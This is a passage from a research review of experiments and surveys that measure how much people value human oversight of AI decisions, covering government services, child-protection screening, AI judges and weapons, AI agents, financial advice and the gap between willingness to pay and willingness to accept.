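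On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in government averaged 3.21 among people who read about officials and 3.71 among those who read about beneficial AI. But the feeling of losing control was also higher in the AI group, at 4.50 compared with 4.14. This feeling averaged 5.43 among people who read about the risk of dependence, and the other two risks had almost the same effect. All three risks also lowered trust below the level for officials, even though the texts about them still mentioned the benefits.

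The rise in trust is weak evidence of how people view AI itself. Only the text about AI included a promise of improvement, so people may have been reacting to the prospect of a better service, whoever provides it. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which is close to that promise. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a version in which officials become equally efficient without AI.

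Wuttke and colleagues interpret the combined result as a trade-off. People do seem to gain trust and lose a sense of control, but nobody in the experiment had to choose between them. The 0.50 gain in trust also can't be weighed against the 0.36 loss in control, because the two scales measure different attitudes. Someone who feels slightly less in control might still happily take the faster tax refund. To find out what people would choose, researchers would have to offer them both systems and vary the size of the efficiency gain.

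The effect of the paragraph about challenging decisions fits the British permit results, in which the right to appeal mattered so much, but it doesn't confirm them. The paragraph described only a danger, and almost any one-sided warning might have had a similar effect. The three warnings were very different, but they raised the sense of lost control by nearly the same amount.

### Child protection, priced in mistakes

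Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons, a doctoral researcher at Birkbeck in London, designed an experiment that makes people choose between a safeguard and fewer mistakes. He registered it under the name Daniel Gibbons as *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025), and planned to survey 2,211 British adults in July and August 2025. Searches by name and topic found no published results.

Respondents imagine that they work for a council and have to choose a computer program to help social workers screen reports about children who may be at risk. They first read that, of every 100 children referred, social workers without a program judge 80 correctly, wrongly close the cases of 10 who are at risk of harm, and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe.

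Each program lowers these two numbers by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The programs also differ in how much they disclose about themselves and about each child's case. Some only make a recommendation to the social worker, while others make a preliminary decision that stands unless the social worker overrides it.

The questionnaire by Bogiatzis-Gibbons includes a sample choice. Subtracting its figures from the baseline of 10 errors of each kind gives the number of mistakes that would remain:

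| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk children missed, per 100 referred | 8 | 0 |
| Safe children investigated, per 100 referred | 0 | 4 |
| Role of the program | Recommends | Decides unless overridden |
| Information about the program | Public, easy to understand | Not public |
| Information about each prediction | For social workers and parents | For social workers only |

Option 2 makes half as many mistakes and misses no child at risk. Someone who picks Option 1 may value the social worker's freedom or the openness, or may particularly dislike investigating innocent families. Researchers need thousands of choices between options that combine these features differently to tell these reasons apart.

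The number of extra mistakes people would accept for a safeguard is the safeguard's coefficient divided by the coefficient for avoiding one mistake, just as dividing by the coefficient for money gives the amount they would pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having a program only recommend adds 0.30 to an option's attractiveness, one fewer missed child adds 0.15, and one fewer needless investigation adds 0.05. People would then accept 2 more missed children per 100 (0.30 / 0.15) or 6 more needless investigations (0.30 / 0.05) to have the program only recommend. They would also consider a missed child three times as bad as a needless investigation.

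In *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care* (2025), the protocol for the experiment, Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to use a mixed logit model, which estimates both the average of these values and how much they differ between people. He also asks respondents how much they trust social workers and whether social workers have the competence, motivation and resources to do their job. If people who trust social workers more would also accept more mistakes to leave the decision with them, that would suggest that their willingness to accept mistakes partly reflects confidence in the profession.

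Unlike in most of the medical experiments, respondents in this one see how many mistakes remain after both the program and the human have acted. If they believe the numbers, whatever they give up should reflect something other than fewer errors, such as accountability. Some may not believe them, because a program in the experiment can eliminate all 20 mistakes, and no real screening system is perfect.

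The result will still not show how much people would give up for a human decision, because every option involves a social worker and the experiment compares only two levels of human oversight. Bogiatzis-Gibbons modelled the option that gives the program a stronger role on a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In his protocol, the social worker can change the program's decision only by explaining clearly why the program is wrong. The question respondents see mentions the override but not the duty to explain, so the two roles may look nearly the same to them.

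The survey also can't measure whether people would tolerate more mistakes than social workers make today, because no program makes things worse and people can only give up an improvement. An effect as small as the 3 or 4 points in the British permit experiment may not show up clearly either, because Bogiatzis-Gibbons calculates that this is about the smallest difference his sample can reliably detect.

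### Rising offers for AI judges and weapons

Both British conjoint experiments make respondents choose an AI system, but Chan and Kurtis let them keep a human system instead. They planned to survey 1,500 Americans in the second half of May 2026 and randomly assign each to one of four groups of 375. Two groups consider autonomous weapons and two consider AI judges. In each pair, one group reads about AI that acts alone and the other about AI with human oversight, meaning that a human authorises each decision or can override it. Searches found no published results for this experiment either.

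Respondents first say whether they would support the AI system if it produced the same outcomes as humans. They then receive a series of better offers. In the case of judges, the offers are improvements in public safety of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Anyone who still refuses at 30% is then offered 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The lowest offer a person accepts is their switching point, a form of willingness to accept (WTA).

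Respondents go through the same steps for two other outcomes, lower cost and equal treatment of different groups (or, for weapons, protection of civilians). A person who refuses every offer on one outcome is a never-switcher for that outcome, and the strictest never-switchers refuse every offer on all three. The registration doesn't define a 100% improvement, which could mean that a problem disappears or that a success rate doubles.

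Comparing the groups' switching points shows how much respondents value oversight. In an invented example, if the median respondent accepts AI judges with oversight for a 10% gain in public safety but demands 30% when the AI acts alone, oversight is worth 20 percentage points of improvement. The comparison uses medians because respondents who never switch have no switching point to average, and even the median is undefined once half the group never switches.

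Chan and Kurtis also measure how much of one outcome people would sacrifice to gain on another. Someone might accept AI judges that improve public safety by 20% as long as equal treatment gets no more than 5% worse. A few such answers for each pair of outcomes give a trade-off frontier, the line between the combinations that people on average accept and those they refuse. If the frontiers involving cost slope differently from the one between safety and equality, people treat savings as a different kind of compensation.

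In the last task, which uses real money, the researchers set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against such uses of AI. The money goes to Stop Killer Robots for the weapons groups and to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law for the others. Participants who leave the donation at $100 receive a $0.75 bonus, those who raise or lower it by $50 receive $0.50, and those who double or cancel it receive nothing. An opponent of AI judges who doubles the donation therefore gives up $0.75.

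The sacrifice is real but very small. Chan and Kurtis will carry out the choice of only one participant, picked at random, so doubling the donation costs each of the 1,500 an average of a twentieth of a cent. Even the selected participant gives up just 75 cents to move $100. The task can show which side people are on, but little about how strongly they feel. Some participants might also double the donation because they support the Lawyers' Committee's other work.

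Participants can also let a computer choose at random, an option Chan and Kurtis intend for people who don't care. Chan and Kurtis describe deciding personally and using the computer as having the same expected bonus of $0.35, the average of the five possible bonuses. But a participant who decides personally can get the $0.75 bonus by leaving the donation unchanged. People who care only about the bonus should do that, and they will look the same as people who think $100 is the right amount.

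### Refusing every offer

A never-switcher may hold, as a moral rule, that only a human should send another human to prison, no matter how much crime would fall. The refusal may also be what valuation researchers call a protest answer, which is a reaction to the survey and not a measure of how much the respondent values the good. The respondent might not believe that an AI judge could improve public safety by 100%, might distrust whoever would run it, or might find the question offensive.

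The distinction matters because researchers often remove protest answers, as the Swedish road-safety researchers did in one of their analyses. Suppose that 40 of 100 people accept AI judges for a 5% improvement, 30 demand 20%, and 30 refuse every offer. The median person demands 20%, but the median drops to 5% if researchers remove the 30 who refuse. If those 30 refused because of a moral limit, removing them makes the improvement that the median person demands look a quarter as large as it is.

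Some evidence suggests that moral views limit the trade-offs people will accept. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes surveys of representative samples of Americans, in which a majority of AI's opponents said they wouldn't change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. The researchers consider this the hallmark of moral conviction. They also found that people's moral views about AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions go together, as if they expressed one general attitude.

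A defender of the protest interpretation would point out weaknesses in this evidence. The majority is of opponents, not of all Americans. Opponents give up nothing by saying that nothing would change their minds, and those who don't believe AI could be safe may be rejecting the question's premise while appearing to answer it. The same person may also object to an AI picture, which would suggest a general attitude toward AI rather than a considered limit on its use in court.

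*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) introduces a working paper on American jobs by Friis and Riley, who distinguish objections to AI's performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections of principle, which don't. Chan and Kurtis apply this test to individuals by making rising offers. The test identifies people whose objections fade, but it can't show whether people who refuse every offer object on principle or don't believe the promised improvement, because someone who doesn't believe in a 30% improvement is unlikely to believe in one of 100%.

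The British permit experiment puts a rough limit on how common absolute refusal was. Suppose some respondents always chose the visa system in which the official had the larger share, whatever its accuracy or cost, and everyone else was indifferent to the official's share. The first group would pick a system with a 75% share 87.5% of the time and one with no share 12.5% of the time, a gap of 75 points. The actual gap was 4 points, so they would make up about 5% of the sample (4 / 75). The group could be larger only if other respondents preferred the algorithm and offset its choices. Respondents who opposed all AI could not reject both systems.

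Bogiatzis-Gibbons's respondents can't refuse both programs either. Some might always choose the program that only recommends. His main model assumes that preferences follow a bell curve, so it would treat these people as willing to switch for a large enough gain. A small group with an absolute rule could then look like wider disagreement in the population.

Chan and Kurtis are better placed to investigate the reasons. They ask people whether sentencing or warfare involves values that should never be compromised, whether wrong decisions can be reversed, and whether they expect the authorities to take any notice of the survey. They also ask people to explain their choices in their own words. Never-switchers who regard the values as absolute and took the survey seriously would be hard to dismiss as protesters. However, the registration doesn't list a question about whether respondents believed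 the improvements on offer. Disbelief is the most obvious reason for a protest, and only the written explanations might reveal it.

Comparing refusals across outcomes will also help show which reasons for using AI people object to. If 40% refuse AI judges at any saving but only 15% refuse them at any gain in public safety, at least 25% reject cost savings as a reason for using AI judges but would accept them for a large enough gain in safety. A government that defended AI judges by citing the savings would then create avoidable opposition.

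Comparing the groups could be even more informative. If far fewer people refuse every offer when a human can override the AI, then many refusals are about AI acting alone, and a human override could address them without a larger improvement. With 375 people in each group and about 30% refusing, the difference would have to be around 7 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

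## What people pay and do when they hand their own tasks to AI

Visa applicants have no alternative to the Home Office, but people can decide for themselves whether an AI agent books their flights or advises them on an investment. Sceptics of the survey evidence regard such private choices as the real test. They expect people who tell pollsters that humans should stay in control to stop insisting on this once using AI is convenient.

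### Prices for an AI agent

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults what they would pay to have AI agents do everyday tasks. The study defined an agent as a program that can interpret inputs, make decisions and act independently to achieve the user's goals. Between April and July 2026, each respondent judged nine tasks, one picked at random from each of nine areas of life. Respondents rated how much of each task they would want the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), then typed in what they would pay for an automated version, both as a one-time service and as a monthly subscription.

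| Area | Median one-time payment | Median monthly payment | How much the AI should do (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | $5 | $3 | 2.40 |
| Communication | $6.50 | $5 | 2.37 |
| Learning | $10 | $5 | 2.26 |
| Household | $10 | $5 | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | $10 | $5 | 2.07 |
| Workplace | $15 | $8.99 | 1.96 |
| Physical health | $10 | $5 | 1.95 |
| Creative work | $10 | $5 | 1.93 |
| Mental health | $5 | $2 | 1.51 |

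Across all areas, the median answer was $10 for a one-time service and $5 a month for a subscription. About three in ten answers were zero for each. One person entered $200,000 for a single task.

The tasks people most want to delegate to AI aren't necessarily the ones they would pay the most for. They were keenest to delegate travel tasks but offered almost the least for them. They offered the most for workplace tasks, which they were only moderately keen to delegate. Free apps already plan routes and find restaurants, which probably lowers what people would pay for help with travel, so a low offer doesn't mean people want to keep a task for themselves.

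The ratings show more clearly which tasks people want to keep for themselves. In mental health, respondents wanted the AI to do nothing in 31.8% of cases, about twice the overall share of 16.0%. These tasks included keeping a journal and reflecting on one's own mood, which seem to lose their purpose if someone else does them. People were divided on personal finance, with 18.7% wanting no AI involvement and 17.0% wanting the AI to do everything.

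People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less, although trust in the agent mattered far more. A more reliable agent might persuade someone who fears mistakes to delegate a task, but not someone who writes stories because they enjoy writing.

The general public would probably pay less than the people in this sample. All of them had used AI before, 62% had a positive view of it, and more than half used chatbots at least daily.

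### Whether people pay, and how much

Because so many answers were zero, Wheeler and colleagues used a two-part model. It first estimates the chance that someone offers anything at all, and then the size of the offer among those who do:

expected payment = chance of paying anything × average payment among those who pay.

Trust and a desire for automation predict whether people pay, but not how much. For a one-time service, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale raised the odds of a positive offer by 45%, enough to move someone from a 70% chance of paying to about 77%. Each extra point of desired automation raised the odds by 43%. Among the 1,729 positive offers, neither had a statistically significant relationship with the amount.

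The amount people offered depended more on how they expected the AI to affect their finances. Each extra point on the scale of expected savings went with an offer about 17% higher. People who expected the AI to increase their expenses also offered more, by about 11% per point, perhaps because they pictured a more elaborate service. The results for subscriptions were similar.

If trust decides who buys, a company that adds a human check to its agent might gain customers without being able to charge its existing ones more. The model can't confirm this because it shows only correlations between answers. Most people who pay already trust the agent, so trust varies less among them and can explain less of the difference in what they offer. The model controls for the task but, as Wheeler and colleagues describe it, not for the respondent's income, which presumably has a strong effect on the amounts.

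### The price of control is missing

All these figures are prices for handing a task over. Respondents had to imagine whether the agent would ask for their approval, so one person might offer $10 for an agent that checks every booking with them, and another might offer $10 never to hear about bookings again. To measure what people would pay to keep control, researchers would have to offer two versions of the same agent, one that asks for approval before it acts and one that doesn't, and compare what people would pay for each.

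Offers of zero don't measure the value of control either. Respondents offered nothing for a one-time service in 700 cases but rejected AI involvement in about 416. So in at least 284 cases, they wanted the AI's help but wouldn't pay for it. Since people already control most of these tasks, willingness to accept (WTA) would be the more natural measure of how much they value that control.

Indirect evidence suggests that people want to stay involved. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents trusted an AI agent less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43). Wheeler and colleagues also asked how the AI should do each task, and concluded from the answers that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find suitable times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

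That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly asked for approval, review or the power to override the AI, while 48.0% asked it to carry out the task or produce the result. The 8.8% probably understates how many people want such control, because the question didn't mention supervision and wasn't shown to people who wanted no AI involvement. Even so, most people who were open to using an agent didn't mention final authority unprompted.

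People seem to enjoy control when they have it. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), people played a cooking game with AI partners and rated them as more effective and more enjoyable when they could direct the partners' behaviour. These ratings don't show what players would give up for that control.

### A banker behind the advice

At a German savings bank, human involvement changed what customers did when real money was at stake. The bank was exploring whether to let customers invest in personal loans. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right about 73% of the time. Then 27 of the bank's advisers assessed loans using the AI's risk ratings, with the final say on whether to recommend each loan. Their recommendations often differed from the AI's but were not significantly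 more or less accurate.

In autumn 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches, and the analysis covers 130 of them. Customers received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, first without advice and then with advice. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to receive advice from the AI alone, from a banker who had worked with the AI, or from a banker with no mention of AI. The last two groups received the same advice, and only its description differed.

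After accounting for differences in the advice, Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' final decisions matched it 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker with AI than when it came from AI alone. The effect was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the safer ones. The 9-point effect was not statistically significant, and the study had so few customers that the difference between the two effects may be due to chance. On the four loans for which both sources gave identical advice, customers followed the banker with AI 79% of the time and the AI alone 68% of the time.

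Yang and colleagues think the banker reassured customers emotionally rather than convincing them that the advice was better. Customers followed the banker who used AI no more than the banker who apparently worked alone, so they don't seem to have believed that two advisers are better than one. They could still have believed that any banker is better than an AI. To address this, a later online experiment gave all 100 German-speaking participants the same advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. The researchers conclude that greater emotional trust in a human adviser was the main reason people followed the advice more, especially when they were uncertain.

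The banker made a difference even with money at stake, which the sceptics would not have predicted. But the money was a gift from the researchers, who paid out only 20 of roughly 2,700 decisions, chosen by lottery. No customer had to pay for the banker or wait longer to get one. Customers also made the final decision themselves in every group, so the experiment measures the influence of another person's judgement and provides little evidence of how much people value their own control.

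Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised final payoffs by about 45%, because seven of the ten recommendations were right. If the AI's advice had been worse and the banker hadn't caught the errors, the same reassurance would have led more people into bad investments.

### A story rated lower and bought anyway

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from an experiment on fiction. In December 2024, Abel and Johnson gave 654 Americans a short story about a professor who struggles with the rise of AI (*AI Bias for Creative Writing*, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half of the readers that ChatGPT wrote the story and led the other half to believe that Brown did.

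The researchers interrupted the story and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to finish it, and how many minutes they would spend typing out a text to do so. A random draw would then set the price. Only readers who had offered at least that much would pay the price and see the ending. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader. Offering 30 risks paying 25 for it, and offering 10 risks missing it at a price of 15, so the reader does best by answering truthfully.

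Readers who thought the story was by AI rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower and found it less authentic and more predictable. But the amounts of money and work they offered differed from the other group's by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. They also spent about as long reading. The estimates for money and work are precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than 0.18 standard deviations.

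The readers then said whether they would have offered a different amount if a human had written the story instead of AI, or the reverse. Of these readers, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made almost no difference to how much money or work people offered.

Hypocrisy is not the only possible explanation. Readers made their offers halfway through, when they may have wanted to know what happened, and someone who would never start a book by AI might still finish one. The group that claimed to prefer human writing had only about 240 members, too few to detect a modest difference. Of those who would pay more for human writing, 64% gave writers' livelihoods as a reason, but the payment was deducted from their bonus and was not a royalty, so paying more would not obviously have helped any writer.

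The experiment also tests how people value human authorship, not human control. A dull AI story wastes a few minutes, and it involves no decision for a human to check or reverse. The result is a good reason to doubt people who say they would pay extra for human-made products, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a patient would pay for a doctor to check an AI diagnosis.

### Giving up the final say

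Three experiments address the question more directly because they varied whether people kept the right to decide. In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025), participants compared a human expert with an algorithm. Each would either recommend a choice, which the participant could accept or reject, or decide automatically. Each also offered either a large or a small benefit. The abstract reports 841 participants, but the three samples described in the paper add up to 631.

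Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how many points each advantage moved their ratings towards the adviser that offered it. Where there are two numbers, the effect differed between the expert and the algorithm.

| Experiment | Participants | Larger benefit | Effect of the larger benefit | Effect of keeping the final say |
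|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 211 | 21% return instead of 3% | 2.1–2.4 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Investing, with £1 of real money | 210 | 21% return instead of 3% | 1.9–2.0 | Not significant |
| Dating, imagined | 210 | 95% accurate match instead of 75% | 1.2–1.3 | 1.7 |

These results allow a rough estimate of how much people valued control, which Schaap and Bosse do not calculate. If preference rises in a straight line with the benefit, the final say over an imagined investment was worth 4 to 6 percentage points of return (for the algorithm, 0.50 / 2.40 × 18). In dating, where people were evidently less willing to let a machine choose for them, it was worth about 26 to 28 points of accuracy, more than the whole difference between the good matchmaker and the bad one.

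When the investment involved real money, having the final say no longer had a detectable effect, as the sceptics would expect. Schaap and Bosse also cite forecasting research in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether they used that advice.

The two investment experiments differed in how much was at stake as well as in whether the money was real. In the imagined version, participants who gave up control would have 10% of their monthly income automatically taken from their bank account and invested. In the real version, they had only a pound that the researchers had just given them, so losing control of it was not much of a loss. Participants did respond to small sums, since a difference in returns of only 18 pence moved them by about two points. But profit is easy to care about in any amount, whereas a veto is useful mainly when a mistake would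 hurt. To separate the effect of real money from that of low stakes, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with sums that people would mind losing.

The dating result doesn't refute the sceptics either, since nobody went on a date. But it does show that people value control more in some parts of life than in others, so a test with small investments can't settle how they would act elsewhere. When returns and control were balanced across the two advisers, participants showed no significant preference for the human expert in either investment experiment and only a slight one in dating, so they didn't simply dislike machines.

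### Buying a product and choosing a rule

Even if people always picked the convenient option, they could still want rules that limit it. One reader who boycotts AI fiction gives up a cheap story without saving any writer's job, because one purchase is too small to matter, but a rule that applied to every publisher might save jobs. That reader can consistently buy the AI story and vote for the rule, just as someone can drive to work every day and vote for a tax on traffic.

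Private choices also carry less risk, because a customer who dislikes an AI agent can cancel the subscription, while a defendant can't opt out of an AI judge. Schaap and Bosse expect people to adopt many technologies that reduce their control, because people often trade control for other benefits. They see this as a reason for a public debate about whether society wants these technologies on a large scale, not as proof that it does.

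This reply works best when one person's use of AI affects others. Suppose a law required every agent to get its user's approval before acting, and this added $2 a month to the price. Someone who wouldn't pay that for approval on their own agent might still support the law, because without it other people's agents could flood their doctor's booking system with appointments nobody needs.

What people do as consumers is harder to dismiss when a rule protects only the buyer, because consumers would be the ones paying for it. If people turn down the approval step at $2, knowing what it does, then forcing them to buy it needs some other justification, such as evidence that they underestimate the risk.

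Researchers could ask the same people how much they would pay for an approval step on their own agent and whether they would vote to require one on everyone's agent at a stated cost to themselves. The Swedish road-safety survey, which measured what people would pay for private and public versions of the same protection, could serve as a model.

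## How reference points and messages change the value people give

Researchers who ask people what they would pay for an approval step on their AI agent have to tell them whether the agent already has one. A customer whose agent now spends money without asking would be buying a veto, while a customer whose agent asks before every purchase would be paying to keep one. Both would end up with the same agent, but the second may well offer more. This is because of what psychologists call loss aversion, the tendency for losing something to hurt people more than gaining the same thing pleases them.

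### Four prices for one approval step

Suppose an AI agent pays a household's bills, and the approval step makes it ask the customer before paying any bill above $50. A researcher could ask the customer four different questions, depending on whether the agent already has this step and whether the customer would pay or receive money. The prices in the last column are invented.

| Starting point | Question | Measure | Price per month |
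|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't ask | What would you pay for an agent that asks? | WTP to gain | $5 |
| The agent doesn't ask, but the company is about to add the step for free | What discount would you take instead of the step? | WTA to forgo a gain | $10 |
| The agent asks, but the company plans to remove the step | What would you pay to keep it? | WTP to avoid a loss | $10 |
| The agent asks | What discount would make you give it up? | WTA to bear a loss | $20 |

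These prices assume that the step is worth $10 to the customer when they see nothing as a loss, and that losses weigh twice as heavily as gains. Two is a typical value. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 607 estimates in which the average was between 1.8 and 2.1.

In the first row, the customer gains a step worth $10 but loses money, which counts double, so $5 is the most they would pay. In the second row they choose between two gains, and in the third between two losses, so the doubling makes no difference. In the last row they lose the step, which now weighs as much as $20, and only a $20 discount makes up for it. In general, if the step is worth G and losses weigh λ times as much as gains,

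WTP to gain = G / λ and WTA to bear a loss = λ × G.

The second price is λ² times the first, so it is four times as high when λ is 2. In standard economic theory, all four prices would be close to $10, because the customers differ only in that some are a few dollars richer.

The factor of four also assumes that a routine payment feels like a loss. If a monthly bill doesn't feel like a loss, the first two prices are both $10 and the last two are both $20. The price then depends on whether the customer has the step today, not on whether they pay or receive money. Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by asking all four questions in a survey, but not by asking only for WTP.

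### What buyers would pay and sellers would accept

The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more to give up a thing than one would pay to get it. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested whether loss aversion causes this effect. In surveys of 4,000 American adults, each person priced two lottery tickets, once as an owner who could sell them and once as a buyer. A typical ticket gave a 50% chance of winning about $10. The researchers paid people according to randomly chosen answers, so careless pricing could cost them money.

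On average, people demanded 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it. For a ticket with an expected value of $5, they would demand $4.50 and pay $3.40. Although 58% of people demanded more than they would pay, 30% appeared to demand less. That 30% falls to as little as 15% if borderline answers are counted differently. The median person's selling price was only 1.18 times their buying price, far below the factor of four in the example.

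More surprisingly, the two prices were almost unrelated (correlation of about −0.1), so what someone would pay for a ticket barely predicts what they would demand for it. Carelessness can't explain this. In an earlier version with 3,000 participants, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (2019), people who set a high price for one ticket usually set a high price for the other when they were selling both (correlations of 0.67 to 0.71) or buying both (0.74 to 0.79).

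A simple loss-aversion account does not easily explain this near-zero correlation between buying and selling prices. If people differ mainly in how much they hate losses, those who hate them most should demand the most as sellers and pay the least as buyers, so the correlation should be strongly negative. It should be strongly positive if people differ mainly in how much they like a gamble, because those who like it should both pay more and demand more. The correlation would be near zero only if the two effects cancelled almost exactly.

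Chapman and colleagues also measured loss aversion separately, for example by asking how large a possible loss people would risk for an equal chance of a fixed gain. People who disliked losses more in these gambles should have shown a larger endowment effect. Two of the three measures had no clear relationship with the endowment effect, and on the third, people who disliked losses more showed a smaller effect.

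Not all the evidence agrees. The correlation between the two prices was 0.32 among the 5% of participants who scored highest on a short intelligence test, and 0.13 in five earlier studies with 790 participants in total. A German study with a physical object found a larger endowment effect among people who disliked losses more, but a later study with a representative German sample found no such link.

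Caution could explain the gap instead. Suppose a customer thinks the approval step is worth somewhere between $5 and $20. A cautious customer won't pay more than $5 for it or sell it for less than $20. These prices match the first and last rows of the table, and the customer doesn't have to be loss averse to give them. The top and bottom of the range could also vary independently from person to person, which would fit the low correlation.

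Few people know how often a human check stops an AI's mistake, so their range may be wide. If caution causes the gap, telling them how often the check works should narrow it, but if loss aversion causes it, the gap could remain even when people know exactly what they would lose.

If people value oversight the way they value lottery tickets, which they may not, researchers can't work out one person's willingness to accept from the same person's willingness to pay. Lewandowska's estimate that Australians would pay A$79 a visit for a doctor's approval does not show how large a discount they would need to go without it. Multiplying that estimate might give roughly the right average discount, but it wouldn't identify the patients who would need the largest one, because they may not be the ones who would pay the most.

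### Choosing a human when money is at risk

Loss aversion might also affect whether people want a human involved at all. Two sets of experiments tested this by varying whether participants could gain or lose money. Because participants risked losing money rather than oversight, the results don't show how strongly people hold on to a human check they already have.

Bizer and colleagues had 200 students at a German university complete a tiring coding task. Half received €5 in cash and then faced an investment that could lose them €3. The other half received €2 and could win €3 more. Everyone chose whether a robo-adviser or a human expert would make the investment. The robo-adviser had a 70% chance of the good outcome and the expert a 60% chance, so choosing the expert cost an average of 30 cents. In both groups, students ended up with either €2 or €5.

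Among the students who could lose money, 23% chose the expert, compared with 9% of those who could win it. Bizer and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected fear of loss to push students towards the better odds. They suggest that people avoid algorithms more when the consequences seem more serious. However, one group received €5 and the other €2 for the same work, which may also have influenced their choices.

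Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, found an effect in the other direction. When participants earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred to delegate a task to a human, even when the AI had proved better at it. When they lost money for poor performance, they chose the human and the AI at similar rates. This held for tasks of different complexity and different amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman argue that the threat of a loss makes people more aware of their situation.

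Greater awareness can't easily explain why more of the German students picked the option with plainly worse odds. Perhaps the threat of a loss made choices less one-sided, since the share choosing a human rose from a very low level in one case and fell from a high one in the other. That is a guess based on experiments that differ in many ways. Bizer and colleagues report that another study, by Lin and colleagues, found that potential losses changed people's trust in recommendations from humans but not from an algorithm. A company therefore can't predict from this research whether warning customers about losses will make them want a human.

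### A parallel from privacy

The closest test of whether people value a protection more when they already have it concerns privacy, not AI. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. The researchers could link purchases on a $12 card to the shopper's name, but not purchases on a $10 card, so choosing anonymity meant giving up $2. Some shoppers received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

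| Starting point | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Had the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% |
| Had neither card, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Had neither card, $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Had the identified $12 card | 9.7% |

Shoppers in all four groups could leave with either of the same two cards. Judging by the first group, about half of shoppers value anonymity at $2 or more, but judging by the last, fewer than one in ten do. Both bins of cards were within reach, so swapping took no effort. The shoppers also seem to have understood the offer, since 95.7% of a fifth group chose the anonymous card when it was worth $12 and the identified one was worth $10.

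Across the two groups that started without a card, 36% of people chose anonymity. Starting with the anonymous card raised that share by 16 percentage points, and starting with the $12 card lowered it by 26. The sample is too small to tell which effect is larger, but reluctance to give up $2 clearly contributed to the gap, along with attachment to privacy. People asked in surveys to pay for a human check may show the same reluctance to give up money.

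The value people place on oversight could be as unstable as the value they place on privacy, because neither usually has its own market price and people find it hard to say what harm either one prevents. But a human check on a cancer diagnosis matters far more than a record of someone's shopping, and a hospital could measure how many errors the check prevents, so people might have firmer views about it. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with AI agents, giving half the customers an approval step and the other half a $2 credit, then letting everyone swap.

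Shane Frederick, a marketing professor quoted by Acquisti and colleagues, offers another explanation for the gap. People may demand a high price for their privacy to signal that their dignity is not for sale, and offer little for it because they refuse to accept that they are entitled to only part of it. Someone who believes the state owes them a human decision might likewise turn down a large payment to let an AI judge their benefit claim, yet refuse to pay even $5 for an official to look at it. A survey that measured only willingness to pay would record this person as indifferent.

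People may also give up a protection they value if they can avoid noticing that they are doing so. Svirsky (2025) offered participants a 50-cent bonus or no bonus, and told them that one of the two options meant handing over their Facebook profile. A free click would show which one. Most people (56%) didn't click, and only 40% kept their profile private. Svirsky concludes that people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy will also risk it for 50 cents if they can avoid finding out whether they are giving it up. Few customers might switch on an AI company's approval step if it were in a settings menu, but that would not prove they would reject it if they had to choose openly.

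### When AI already makes some of the decisions

The right reference point is easiest to identify when humans make all the decisions today, or when a service has never involved humans. Many real cases lie in between. For example, a council might receive 100 benefit claims a day, with officials checking 40 and an AI system deciding the other 60 alone. Letting the AI system decide the remaining 40 would take away a check that claimants have now, while having officials check the other 60 would give claimants a new check or restore one they used to have.

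The simplest approach is to use the current situation as the reference point. A council deciding whether to hire more officials needs to know what the change would be worth compared with today, when nobody checks those 60 claims. With this approach, however, an organisation could make oversight look less valuable by removing it without asking. In the approval-step example, the price is $20 when a company asks customers to give up the step, but only $5 when it removes the step first and then offers to sell it back.

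Acquisti and colleagues describe a similar circle for privacy, where people who feel they have little of it value it less and so give more of it away. This is a reason not to treat the present situation as neutral when people never agreed to it. If claimants have a right to a human decision on the 60 claims, it is better to ask what compensation they would need to give up that right, even though the council has already stopped respecting it. If the AI provides a new service, such as advice in the middle of the night, claimants have lost nothing, and their WTP to gain the service is the natural measure.

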